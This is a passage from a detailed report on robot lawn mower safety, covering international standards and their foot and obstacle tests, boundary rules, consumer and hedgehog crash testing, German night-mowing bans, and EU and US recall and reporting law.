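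Newer mowers can try to avoid the collision. The IEC's 2021 text lets a camera or another non-contact sensor replace the bump sensor if the mower never touches a rigid cylinder 25 mm wide and about 15 cm tall. The cylinder must match the background in colour and be at the temperature of its surroundings, so a sensor that detects only bright clothes or warm skin would fail. The cylinder is as thin as a broom handle, which makes it hard to detect, but it is much taller than a small foot lying flat on the grass, so a sensor could pass this test and still miss the foot. The kneeling-child test offers some protection against such a sensor.

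### Crossing the boundary

The most important requirement for the child next door may be that the mower stays on its own lawn. Under SIST's 2021 text, a mower running automatically must not cross the edge of its working area by more than its own length. If it loses the signal marking that edge, it may travel no more than one metre, and its blade must stop within five seconds. The text allows twice these distances and times when there is an electronic fault.

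A mower 70 cm long can therefore go 70 cm past the line, or 1.4 metres with a fault, and still pass. The line is the wire or programmed boundary the owner has set up, which may run exactly along the edge of the property. If there is no fence, a mower that meets the standard can reach a neighbour's toddler sitting half a metre inside her own lawn.

An owner could avoid most of this risk by setting the boundary one mower's length inside the property, but this would leave a strip of grass uncut. The drafters could instead have required the mower to turn before it reached the boundary. That would have shifted the work from the owner to the maker, who has to design the navigation anyway.

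### Stones and software

Robot mowers can also injure people without touching them, by throwing objects. Hay and Spier's example of harm to a bystander is a stone in a neighbour's eye, and the standard's thrown-object test covers this kind of harm. Of all the tests, it is the most plainly meant to protect people standing nearby. The laboratory runs the mower inside an enclosure whose floor has coconut matting and tubes for injecting objects. Target panels surround the machine and are divided into zones by height.

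Several protections depend on electronics, and the laboratory must repeat their tests while introducing specified faults one at a time. If the circuit is programmable, its software must also include measures to control a listed set of faults and errors. An assessor checks these measures under a separate annex.

This evaluation mainly covers what happens when electronics fail, but a camera can work as its maker intended and still misclassify a child in a green coat as a bush. The cylinders usefully test whether the sensor detects a small object, but they do not represent a child who is moving, crouching or wearing a coat. A pass applies only to the software installed on the day of the test, so it is weaker evidence after an update.

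### Warnings and wildlife

The standard protects people partly through signs that tell them to read the instructions, not to ride on the machine and to keep a safe distance while it is running. For mowers in public areas, CENELEC's 2018 amendment to *Safety of household and similar appliances* adds the words "Warning! Automatic lawnmower! Keep away from the machine! Supervise children!" Adults can act on such warnings, but a toddler cannot read them, and her parents may never see a label on a machine in somebody else's garden.

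Warnings are reasonable for dangers that remain after a maker has done what it can to the design, but they are a poor substitute for a better design when the person at risk is two years old. The foot probes protect a child that age better because they work whether or not anyone pays attention.

The standard does not protect hedgehogs. Its scope states that environmental aspects, except noise, "have not been considered", and its tests model only human feet and fingers. A mower can meet every requirement and still kill wildlife at night, which helps explain why German towns have banned night mowing. Adding a model hedgehog would fit the way the standard already works, but it would be hard to agree on its size, its softness and how close a mower may come to it.

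### How long a new test takes to reach the lawn

The early editions did not test for a child's foot, and child probes were added later. The 2012 edition had no standing-child probe. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), which adapted that edition for Europe, illustrates only one foot probe test, which later texts call the adult test.

| Year | International standard | European version |
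|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First edition | |
| 2015 | | First edition, based on the 2012 text |
| 2017 | Second edition, with the standing-child probe | |
| 2018 | | Standing-child probe added |
| 2020 | Kneeling-child probe added | Kneeling-child probe added |
| 2021 | New rules for obstruction sensors | Text aligned with the IEC's 2017 and 2020 changes |

In both the 2020 and 2021 amendments, the IEC committee recommended that countries wait at least 36 months after publication before adopting the new text, to give makers time to redesign their products and laboratories time to buy equipment. If countries followed that advice, the kneeling-child test would not have applied anywhere before February 2023.

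Europe moved slightly sooner. CENELEC approved its kneeling-child test in September 2019, and its 2020 amendment to *Safety of household and similar appliances* gave countries until 27 September 2022 to withdraw conflicting national standards. That deadline also allowed three years, but counted from an earlier date.

A three-year waiting period can allow many serious injuries that the new test would prevent. In the hypothetical mower example, a €40 sensor cuts the probability of injuring a child from 0.0003 to 0.0001. If a country bought 100,000 such mowers a year and every maker waited the full three years to fit the sensor, 300,000 mowers would go without it and cause 60 more injuries over their lifetimes. At €400,000 each, those injuries would cost €24 million, compared with €12 million for the sensors. The delay would be worthwhile only if it saved makers and laboratories more than €12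 million in the cost of changing quickly. In practice some makers will adopt a new test early, so the real loss would be smaller. But the calculation suggests that the waiting period should depend on the change, since a new shape of plastic skirt may take a year to introduce and a new sensor may well take three.

IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026) is a draft successor to the current standard. It would move robot mowers from the household appliance series to the one for tools and garden machinery. It would also raise the maximum battery voltage from 75 to 250 volts, which would bring more powerful machines under the standard. Its scope refers to hazards that "all persons" encounter. That wording is welcome because it plainly includes neighbours, but it will protect them only if the tests reflect it.

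People outside the industry can comment on such drafts. The British standards body's comment page for the successor, BSI's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery*, showed no comments. That is weak evidence of public indifference, since people can also comment by email or through other countries' committees, but few parents are likely to look up a draft standard for a machine they do not own.

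### Legal force in Europe

The standard is voluntary in the European Union. Its legal weight comes from the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, which sets essential health and safety requirements for machines. CENELEC's 2015 text describes compliance as "one means of conforming" to those requirements, so a maker may use a different design if it can show that the machine meets them.

Most makers have a good reason to follow the standard anyway. Once the EU cites a standard in its *Official Journal*, a product that meets it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A maker whose product passes the foot tests does not have to make its own case that a foot is safe, but a maker with an unusual design does.

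The presumption attaches to a particular edition of the standard. The 2015 edition kept its harmonised status until 12 January 2020, according to ÚNMZ's *Information system Product regulation*, a Czech government database. Until then, a maker could claim the presumption for a mower that had never been tested with a model of a child's foot, though some makers may have done such a test anyway.

This arrangement lets lawmakers require machines to be safe without learning about blade tips, and lets engineers revise the tests without a new law. It also gives small and large firms the same clear target. The risk is that makers treat meeting that target as their whole duty. If the drafters leave out a hazard or set a limit too low, every mower on the market can share the same weakness while its maker is still presumed to comply with the law.

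The IEC's text provides a partial safeguard, because a mower that passes every test does not necessarily comply with the standard's safety principles if an examiner finds another feature that makes it less safe. An examiner may also accept an unusual design that is substantially equivalent to what the standard describes. These provisions leave room for judgment, but they work only if someone looks beyond the checklist. Outside testers can do that, regulators can order a dangerous model off the market, and a court may have to decide how much passing the tests proves.

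### The American rule for mowers with a driver

In the United States, walk-behind power mowers must meet a binding federal rule, 16 CFR Part 1205, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) developed and which took effect on 30 June 1982. Makers and importers must certify that their mowers comply, as CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers Walk Behind* explains. Unlike European makers, American makers of these mowers cannot choose another route to compliance.

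But the rule applies to a machine that an operator normally controls while walking behind it, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database. A robot mower has no such operator, so it appears to fall outside the definition.

The rule's two main protections also assume that someone is holding the handle. Under CPSC's *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers, 16 C.F.R. Part 1205*, the blade must stop within three seconds after the operator lets go of the controls. This helps bystanders indirectly, since the blade keeps turning only while someone is there who might see them. A robot mower has no such person and must rely on its lift, tilt and obstruction sensors instead.

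The other protection is a foot probe test much like the European one. CPSC's *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers* explains that this test covers the rear of the mower and the area around the discharge chute, because it is meant to protect the operator's feet. The robot mower test instead covers the entire machine, because a child could approach from any side.

The CPSC also weighed the rule's drawbacks mostly from the user's side. In its findings, published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it accepted that mowers might become heavier and need more maintenance. It expected these effects to be slight and thought consumers' greater sense of security would more than make up for them. That approach is sensible for a rule that protects the person who buys and pushes the mower, but a rule for robot mowers would also have to count the benefit to neighbors.

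## Testing robot mowers independently of their makers

The mower standard covers only the kinds of victim its drafters chose to model, which do not include hedgehogs. Buyers also can't tell from a pass which of two mowers is safer. A maker could run harder tests and publish the results, but bad results would put buyers off, and good ones would let it advertise a benefit that goes mostly to neighbours and wildlife rather than to buyers. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, offered to include manufacturers' mowers in a crash test, but only STIHL and Husqvarna supplied any.

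Consumer organisations and wildlife researchers have done much of the public testing, which is expensive for groups funded by magazine sales or grants. Choice's *How we test robot lawnmowers* explains that the Australian organisation shares costs and expertise with its counterparts abroad so that it can test more models.

### Model feet and arms

Stiftung Warentest, the main German consumer organisation, tested eight mowers in 2018 with mock feet and fingers. All eight detected a standing child, but two ran over the dummy feet of a crawling child, according to The Star (2018). The test exposed this weakness more than a year before CENELEC approved a kneeling-child test in September 2019, though it may not have prompted the CENELEC test.

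*Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022) reported that no mower in the organisation's 2022 test injured the model child's foot, but almost all of them cut the model arm. This may help explain why, in 2024, the testers marked down even the mowers that met the official standard on children's feet.

A safety failure would normally earn a mower the grade "poor", but according to Jungfer, the testers gave "sufficient" for safety in 2024. If every model fails, a harsh grade does not help a buyer choose between them, but a mild one makes it easier for makers to accept the result. More important for the child next door, a camera-guided mower in the same test repeatedly headed for the neighbouring lawn, and probably only the fence stopped it.

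The British organisation Which? puts a model foot wearing a trainer in the mower's path at several angles. Martin's *How we test robot lawn mowers* describes its rating scale, on which the best mowers stop, switch off the blade and reverse, while the worst climb onto the foot and keep cutting. Consumer NZ runs a similar test with a fake foot and penalises any mower that keeps moving forward and cutting.

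Which? bases 60% of its score on cutting, 20% on ease of use, 10% on quietness and 5% each on instructions and construction, with no separate share for safety. It lowers the score of a mower that mounts the foot and keeps cutting, but a mower that stops perfectly seems to gain nothing over one that stops late. This gives makers a reason to avoid the worst failure but little reason to do better. Testing with a trainer is also lenient, because a bare foot is lower and a mower may climb it more easily.

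Makers can object that such tests simulate misuse, since their instructions tell owners to keep people and animals off the lawn. Martin replies that owners cannot always guarantee this. That reply is even stronger when the bystander is a neighbour's child on her own lawn.

### Driving mowers at dead hedgehogs

For the experiment in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, the researchers collected 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They ran each of 18 mowers at animals from four weight classes, ranging from dependent young to large adults. Each animal lay with its back to the mower, lay with its belly to the mower, or stood facing it. A run-up of about three metres let most mowers reach full speed with the blades turning. The researchers filmed all 216 runs and graded the outcomes:

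| Grade | What the mower did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Turned away without touching the hedgehog |
| 1 | Nudged it and turned away |
| 2 | Flipped or partly lifted it and turned away, with no contact from the blades |
| 3 | Drove onto it without breaking the skin |
| 4 | Injured it with the blades |

No mower scored 0. None detected the smallest hedgehogs, under 200 grams, though many of these were so low to the ground that the blades passed over them. Leaving out those harmless passes, the blades injured the hedgehog in 45 of 180 runs. The injuries ranged from small punctures to disembowelment.

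Seven models injured no hedgehogs, while Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 caused injuries in eight of nine runs. A Stiga model drove onto the animal in all nine of its runs but injured it in only two, so its ranking depends on whether a grade of 3 counts as harm. The researchers reported the results both ways, which was sensible because a live animal's movements or softer ground could easily turn a 3 into a 4.

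In the first experiment, mowers with fixed blades caused injuries in 27 of 50 runs, compared with 18 of 130 for mowers with pivoting blades, which fold back when they hit something hard. The second experiment, in 2023, found no clear effect of blade type. The first analysis treated every run as separate evidence, although all 50 fixed-blade runs came from five models, which may have shared other faults. The second allowed for differences between models, but only two of its 19 mowers had fixed blades, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Fixed blades are probably worse, given how they work, but neither experiment shows by how much.

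The 2023 experiment used hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 grams, placed in six positions on a coconut mat. Again, only some models caused injuries. One mower turned away before touching the animal but drove onto it when the researchers repeated the run. Rasmussen and colleagues suspected that the mower had turned away because it sensed something larger in the background, such as their camera.

The researchers tested 17 of the 19 mowers in a hall at Husqvarna's headquarters, and their choice of models depended partly on what was available there. The results may still be right, since the researchers published their full data, and mowers tested in both experiments performed much the same in a private garden as in the hall. But a test that decides which products may carry a safety label should not depend on one maker's premises.

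### How live hedgehogs react

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Facing Danger*, tested whether hedgehogs curl up when threatened, using 50 live animals that were almost ready for release from a rescue centre. They removed the blades from a Husqvarna mower, tied a rope to it, and sent it towards each animal twice at 0.38 metres per second, once with its headlights on and once with them off.

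In 100 encounters, only one hedgehog curled up and 15 ran. In 43, the animal stayed as the handler had placed it, upright with its head tucked in. In the rest, it stood with its snout exposed, facing the mower or turned away from it. Adults were more cautious than young animals, and hedgehogs were generally more cautious the second time, which suggests that some may learn to avoid mowers.

In the experiment, the mower had to stop half a metre short of the hedgehog, or a full metre for the first ten animals. It would have covered the last half metre in about 1.3 seconds, and some hedgehogs might have curled up or fled in that time. Their starting posture may also have made them more likely to stand still. Even so, the results are a much better guide to how a dummy should stand than the common belief that hedgehogs curl up. A hedgehog can run at up to 50 metres a minute and Husqvarna's mowers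 travel at 21 to 39 metres a minute, so most hedgehogs could escape if they tried.

### What a clean record proves

One of the seven models with no injuries in the first experiment, the Gardena Sileno Life, had ten counted runs. A short calculation, which does not come from the hedgehog studies, shows how little ten clean runs prove. If a mower injures a hedgehog in a fraction p of encounters, the probability that it completes n independent runs without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the injury rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

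(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 10, p is about 0.26. A mower that injures one hedgehog in four could therefore get through ten runs by luck.

| Clean runs | Highest injury rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Testing more models produces more clean records by chance. If all 18 mowers had a true injury rate of 10%, each would have a 35% chance of ten clean runs, and about six would finish without an injury. The mowers clearly did not all have the same rate, since some injured hedgehogs in most of their runs. But the experiment cannot show that the seven models with clean records are safer than the three that caused one injury each.

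Rasmussen and colleagues used simulation to estimate how many test runs each mower needs. They took estimated injury rates for 15 mowers, generated 250 artificial sets of results for each of several sample sizes between 25 and 150 runs per mower, and measured how precisely the results recovered the rates at each size. Precision improved much more slowly beyond 50 runs, so they recommended at least 50 per mower.

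That number is good for estimating how dangerous a mower is, but whether the mower may carry a label depends on how much danger the label should allow. Showing with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without an injury. At a rate of 2.5%, a hedgehog that met the mower 40 times would have a 64% chance of being injured at least once, if the risk stayed the same each time.

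### Designing a standard test

Rasmussen and colleagues propose a test with two dummies, one 7 cm tall and lighter than 400 grams, the other at least 10 cm tall and heavier than 600 grams. Each dummy stands on a coconut mat three metres from the mower for 60 runs, facing the mower in 20, turned to the left in 20 and turned to the right in 20. A mower that scores only 0 to 2 is labelled safe for hedgehogs. A mower with a single 3 does not get the label, and one with a single 4 fails the test.

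The smaller dummy is well chosen. In the 2023 tests, the risk of injury rose with the animal's height up to about 7 cm and then fell, presumably because blades pass over lower animals and taller ones set off the mower's sensors. The side-on positions are also worth keeping because they roughly doubled the odds of injury compared with an animal lying on its side, although chance could explain the difference. But neither dummy represents the dependent young that no mower detected in 2020. They seldom leave the nest alone, and a mower whose blades miss them may still drive its wheels over them.

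The evidence on what the dummy should be made of is weaker. Rasmussen and colleagues compared thawed hedgehogs with frozen ones and concluded that firmness did not affect the outcome, which would make a hard plastic dummy acceptable. But they had only 12 frozen animals. Their best estimate was a fourfold difference in the odds of injury, with a margin of error from half the odds to about 33 times the odds, so firmness could still matter. They warned that a faulty dummy could lead makers to change their designs in ways that harm real hedgehogs, and they wanted further work to check the dummy against the results from dead animals.

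They intend to publish instructions so that anyone can 3D-print the dummy. Makers could then test prototypes cheaply, but they could also train a camera to recognize that particular dummy. An official laboratory could guard against this by varying the dummy's colour and spines without telling makers in advance. The dummy's temperature matters too. TechRadar's *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* describes a new kind of detector. If the detector senses body heat, a cold dummy would make the mower look more dangerous than it is.

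The researchers ran all their crash tests in daylight, but light mattered little when mowers detected hedgehogs by bumping into them. None of the 19 mowers in the second experiment had a camera. A test of today's camera mowers should include dusk and darkness, since a mower could pass in daylight but miss every hedgehog at night. It should also specify the cutting height. The first experiment used each mower's highest setting to spare the grass, while the second used the recommended setting.

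In every run of the proposed test, the mower starts at the same distance from the dummy and heads straight for it. This makes results comparable between laboratories, but a camera that recognizes the dummy once will probably recognize it in the next 19 identical runs. The calculation above assumes independent runs, so 60 nearly identical ones are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Varying the distance, the angle and the background would provide more information for little extra effort.

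The rules also need to limit retests. A mower that injures hedgehogs in 1% of runs has a 30% chance of completing all 120 runs without an injury. If its maker could take the test three times and report only the best result, the chance would be 66%.

### Keeping mowers in at night

Cologne, Leipzig, Göttingen and Munich are among the German cities that have banned night mowing without waiting for such a test. In Mainz, an order in force since April 2025 bars robot mowers from running between half an hour before sunset and half an hour after sunrise, according to the City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026). The district of Kassel followed in July 2026, ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reported. DIY stores also began warning customers about the danger that month, according to ntv's *Mähroboter verletzen Igel* (2026).

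The case for these limits rests on injuries in gardens as well as on crash tests. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Greens in the German parliament, reports that the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research recorded 370 hedgehogs with cuts between June 2022 and September 2023, and that 47% of them died. Garden trimmers also cut hedgehogs, so robots may not have caused every case. But injured hedgehogs tend to hide, and the records omit those that die without being found.

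A night ban protects hedgehogs from robot mowers, however safe the model is. It doesn't protect children, and may slightly increase the risk to them, because it moves mowing into the hours when toddlers play outside. This is a reason to pair night limits with better protection for children, and not to treat daytime mowing as safe.

*Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter* (Schuler, 2026) reports that STIHL has responded to calls for a ban by saying that newer machines are better. The tests partly support this. One older STIHL model injured the hedgehog in eight of ten runs in 2020, while the newer iMOW 7 caused few or no injuries in 2023. Rasmussen and colleagues also found that the models they tested for the first time generally did less harm. But Ebner and colleagues report that none of the five models in a 2025 German test reliably avoided hedgehogs, and the older machines are still in people's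 gardens.

The government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposes a night ban. It points out that injuring a protected animal is already a crime, that the authorities lack the staff to check gardens at night, and that the present law punishes actual harm rather than risky behaviour. Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that the cantonal parliament has yet to decide. The staffing objection is serious. The preference for punishing actual harm is less convincing when the owner is asleep, the injured animal crawls away, and nobody can tell which of several mowers hit it.

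Ebner and colleagues would avoid the enforcement problem by putting the duty on makers. Checking one rule in the mowers' software would be far easier than checking thousands of gardens. From 2027, the software in new mowers would prevent them from running between an hour before sunset and an hour after sunrise, whatever the owner's settings. Makers would also have to send a free update to suitable connected mowers already in use, with exceptions for sports clubs' pitches. Some makers already offer night-time parking as a default or a special mode.

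The motion is not law, and a committee of the Bavarian parliament recommended rejecting a separate motion for a nationwide ban, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Bundesweites Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter* (2026). The legal article *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (2026) goes further than either motion and argues that German law on animal welfare and protected species already makes robot mowing illegal at any hour. If courts accepted this argument for every model, makers would have no reason to build a mower that avoids hedgehogs.

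The Greens also want a certified hedgehog test to become a condition of sale by 2030, preferably through a change to the European mower standard. In November 2025, Germany's state environment ministers asked the federal government to seek such product rules from the EU. Researchers and the technology magazine *c't* are developing hedgehog dummies, and according to the motion, the groundwork for a test should be ready by 2027. Cities could then exempt certified mowers from their night bans. That would give buyers who want to mow after dark a reason to pay for a machine that avoids hedgehogs, and makers a reason to submit to the test.

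## Getting an unsafe device off the market

Testing before sale cannot catch every dangerous robotic mower, because some faults appear only after a few summers of use. Somebody then has to connect an injury to a fault, tell the authorities, and get owners to stop using the mower or have it repaired. The first evidence of a fault may be an injury to a neighbour's child, but most of the warnings and remedies go to the owner.

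### Reporting an injury in Europe

Suppose the first person injured by a new model of mower is the child next door. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has governed the reporting of such accidents since 13 December 2024. Once the maker knows about the accident, it must notify the authorities of the country where it happened "without undue delay", giving the model, its identification number and, if known, the circumstances. The duty covers deaths and serious harm to an "individual", so the child need not have bought or used the mower. An importer or shop that hears of an accident must tell the maker.

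All this depends on one of these companies learning of the accident. The owner may keep quiet because he fears a claim, and the child's parents may not know who made the mower. Surgeons who treat several such injuries a year, like those in Klagenfurt, could be the first to see a pattern, but the regulation doesn't require hospitals to report it. It also doesn't require makers to report a near miss as an accident, even though a mower that crosses the boundary and stops just short of a toddler may have the same fault as one that cuts her.

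The parents can go to the authorities themselves. The regulation lets "consumers and other interested parties" complain to national authorities, which must follow up appropriately. The parents can also report a product to the European Commission through a public website, and the Commission must tell them what it did. Both rights are useful to bystanders because neither depends on having bought anything.

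### Whom the safety requirement protects

The regulation allows companies to sell only safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers. A consumer is any person acting outside his or her trade, business, craft or profession, which on a plain reading includes a bystander such as a toddler on her own lawn.

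The same definition seems to leave out a gardener working next door, because he is there for his trade. Under the regulation, companies must also consider the kinds of consumers "using the product", which suggests the owner's household. A court would probably not call a mower safe just because it injured only gardeners, but the wording would be clearer if it covered anyone the product might foreseeably harm. The definition does not cover hedgehogs, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) count environmental risks only if they endanger consumers' health and safety.

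For a robot mower, this definition matters less than it first appears, because machinery law already covers the main hazards. The general regulation fills the gaps:

| Question | Law that applies to a robot mower |
|---|---|
| Is the design safe? | Machinery law, with the general regulation covering any risks it leaves out |
| Must the maker report a serious accident? | General regulation |
| Can an authority order a recall? | Machinery law and EU rules on market surveillance |
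| How do countries warn one another? | General regulation |
| What must the owner receive in a recall? | General regulation |

The Commission gives the example of an electrical device that can learn. If the law on electrical equipment does not cover the risks of learning, the general regulation does. The same reasoning would apply to a mower whose behaviour changes as it learns a garden, if machinery law left out that risk.

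### From a report to an alert

Makers report accidents through a website called the Safety Business Gateway, which immediately passes the information to the relevant national authorities. An authority then has to decide whether the mower is dangerous and what to do about it, so a report does not automatically lead to a public warning.

If the authority or the maker then acts against a serious risk, for example by recalling the mower, the country must enter the measure in Safety Gate, the EU's alert system, within four working days. The Commission has another four working days to check the entry before sending it to the other countries. The public can see the product, the risk and the measures taken.

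Eight working days is quick, but the period starts only when somebody takes action. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for the investigation between the child's injury and the recall, and that investigation is likely to be the slowest part. With only one accident to study, investigators may struggle to tell a software fault from a badly laid boundary wire.

Authorities can act faster against online sales. An online marketplace that receives an order to remove a dangerous product's listing must act on it within two working days. These orders are particularly useful against small importers, which may be hard to trace.

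### The American commission

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for getting unsafe consumer devices off the market. It describes its task as protecting "the public", which includes neighbours, from unreasonable risks of injury. The CPSC can set binding safety rules, but Congress limited this power in 1981, according to Claims Journal (2007). The binding rule for walk-behind mowers does not appear to cover robot mowers, so the main protection against a dangerous robot mower is a recall.

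Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report substantial product hazards to the CPSC. Late reports can bring civil and criminal penalties, as Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements, recalls and recent enforcement actions* explains. In 2026, the CPSC announced that Johnson Health Tech Trading had agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to immediately report a fall hazard in its treadmills. A penalty of that size gives even a large company a reason to report early, if it expects the CPSC to find out about the hazard. Anyone, including a bystander's parents, can report an injury on the CPSC's SaferProducts.gov.

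The CPSC can order a recall, or a company can agree to carry one out in consultation with the agency. Either way, federal law then forbids anyone to sell the product. The ban does not stop people from using a mower they already own.

In May 2025, President Trump fired the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners. They had just voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, who planned to dismiss staff, out of the agency's headquarters. A judge reinstated the commissioners, but an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2026. The judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

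Another commissioner left in August 2025. Before he left, he and Peter Feldman, now the acting chairman, voted to give the chairman almost all of the Commission's powers, to try to keep the agency working without a quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to make decisions. According to Mondaq, no court had ruled on whether this was legal. Two new commissioners restored the quorum on 8 September 2026 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026).

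The future of the Consumer Product Safety Commission is still uncertain because its fiscal 2027 budget request again proposes moving its work into the Department of Health and Human Services. Consumer Federation of America (2026) and 138 other groups and stakeholders have asked Congress to keep the agency independent. The request would cut funding to $135 million, about 10% below the 2025 level. It would keep the staff at 459, as Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports, but that is already 14% lower than before. The agency had even fewer staff in 2007, when about 400 people worked there full-time, less than half as many as in 1980.

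People disagree about how well the reduced agency works. Former staff fear that it is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). According to a CPSC press release, the agency's inspector general reported in October 2026 that its leaders were acting decisively and had set up a centre to identify unsafe products and target illegal shipments. The release also acknowledges continuing problems with managing resources and securing computer systems.

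The agency may well be better at stopping illegal imports but less able to write new rules. That would be a bad tradeoff for bystanders, because a border inspector can block a mower that breaks an existing rule, but someone first has to write a rule requiring mowers to stop at the edge of the lawn.

### What a recall notice records

In April 2008, CPSC (2008) and the importer Kyodo America announced a recall of LawnBott robot mowers, which had cost between $1,750 and $2,750. The notice gave these details:

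| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and a foot could get past the shield at the side |
| Units | About 530 |
| Injuries | One person who lifted the mower suffered minor cuts |
| Remedy | Stop using the mower and register for a repair, available by the end of June |

This recall worked well in one respect, because it began after a minor injury instead of an amputation. Pushing a model foot at the mower can reveal a fault like the gap at its side. The international standard for robot mowers did not appear until four years later.

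In Britain, the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product recall Honda Miimo robotic lawn mower* rated the risk as serious. Repeated bumps could make part of the obstacle sensor stick, so that the mower no longer detected what was in front of it. According to the text republished by Bromley Council, this could injure "vulnerable people in the work area". A new mower could pass every collision test and still develop this fault, so a laboratory would find it only by repeating the tests on a worn machine.

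The Honda notice clearly concerns people other than the operator, although it does not mention neighbours. Bromley Council's text gives no number of injuries, and the only injury in the LawnBott notice was to someone lifting the mower. Neither recall therefore documents an injury to a bystander, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a company can count only the accidents it hears about.

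Other robot mower recalls have concerned fire. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covers about 2,700 charging stations that could short-circuit when damp. A fire can spread to the house next door, but owners have their own obvious reason to prevent one.

### Why recalls fail the people next door

European Union law requires companies recalling a product to contact every affected consumer they can identify. In practice they can identify customers who bought from them directly or registered the product, but not those customers' neighbours. Kyodo America likewise wrote to owners who had registered their LawnBott mowers. Under the EU regulation, a company that cannot reach everyone must publicize the recall more widely, for example through shops, social media and the press.

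A mother who sees such an announcement still has to work out whether it covers her neighbor's machine. A European notice must include the brand and a picture, which helps. But the Honda recall covers particular ranges of serial numbers, which she cannot read from her own yard. In CPSC's *DR Power Equipment Recalls Pilot and Premier Trimmer Mowers*, which covers about 42,860 ordinary walk-behind machines, the model number is on a label on the side of the frame. She would have to ask the owner, who may be out or unwilling to discuss it.

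European recall notices must avoid words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary", and must not play down the danger by saying that no accidents have been reported. American notices routinely state how many injuries the company knows of. The European rule is better for persuading owners to act, since they may take "no injuries" to mean that they can keep using the device. But injury counts help researchers and parents judge the danger, so authorities should publish them separately from the notices.

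Even a neighbour who identifies the mower cannot have it repaired. The company must normally offer the owner a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund, free of charge, but the owner can ignore the offer. The LawnBott owners had particular reason to ignore it, because the recall came in late April and they had to wait until the end of June for the repair, which meant going without the mower for much of the spring.

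If a maker can reach 60% of owners and half of them respond, 70% of the mowers remain dangerous, and a child living beside one of them is no safer. The Commission's guidelines suggest offering discounts or vouchers to encourage owners to respond, which makes particular sense when the repair mainly protects someone else. European notices must encourage owners to share the information "if appropriate". Sharing is clearly appropriate when a mower can cross a boundary, so the notice should tell the owner to warn the neighbours.

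### Repairing a mower by software

A manufacturer can repair a connected mower remotely. In a 2022 recall of about 1,400 mowers whose batteries could overheat, Husqvarna sent out a free software update and replaced the batteries of mowers that had been through more than 1,200 charging cycles, according to CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022). In Britain, the company replaced batteries and issued two mandatory updates, according to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Recall Husqvarna Robotic Lawnmower*. The British recall began in October 2021, four months before the American one.

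Updates can protect bystanders even if the owner takes no interest. The maker could also prevent the mower from starting until it has installed the update. Some owners would resent this, but a recall notice already tells them to stop using the machine.

Software cannot repair every fault. It could not free the stuck sensor in the Honda mower, although it might detect that the sensor had stopped responding and switch off the blade. The Commission also warns that an update might overheat a device by overloading its processor.

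A regulator should first ask how many mowers have installed the update. The maker can count the machines that report back, but some will be offline or stored in sheds for the winter. The maker should therefore compare its count with the number of mowers sold, not the number online. For products without their own EU safety law, authorities can ask for regular progress reports and decide when the correction is complete. That rule does not cover machinery, but it would suit mowers well.

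Installing an update does not prove that it makes the mower safer, and it may take years to tell from accident figures whether it does. Suppose 100,000 mowers injure three children a year, and an update is meant to reduce this to one. Even if the update did nothing, there would be a 20% chance of no more than one injury in the first year, assuming injuries happen independently. After three years, the chance of three or fewer injuries with a useless update would be only about 2%, but no regulator should wait that long to find out whether a recall has worked.

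A laboratory can get an answer much faster if it can reproduce the fault. It would test the mower with the old software, then repeat the test with the new version. If the old software drove the mower onto a model foot in one run out of five, an update that did nothing would have about a 1% chance of producing 20 clean runs. As with the hedgehog dummies, the laboratory should vary the conditions between runs. It should also repeat the other safety tests, in case the update has made the mower better at detecting feet but worse at staying on its own lawn.

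## Bringing a bystander's claim in an American court

A recall may prevent the next injury, but it does not compensate a child the mower has already hurt. If the accident next door happened in the United States, the girl's parents could sue the owner for carelessness and the mower's maker under the law of their state. Before 1916, the claim against the maker would have failed almost everywhere because the family had never bought anything from it.

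### How strangers gained the right to sue

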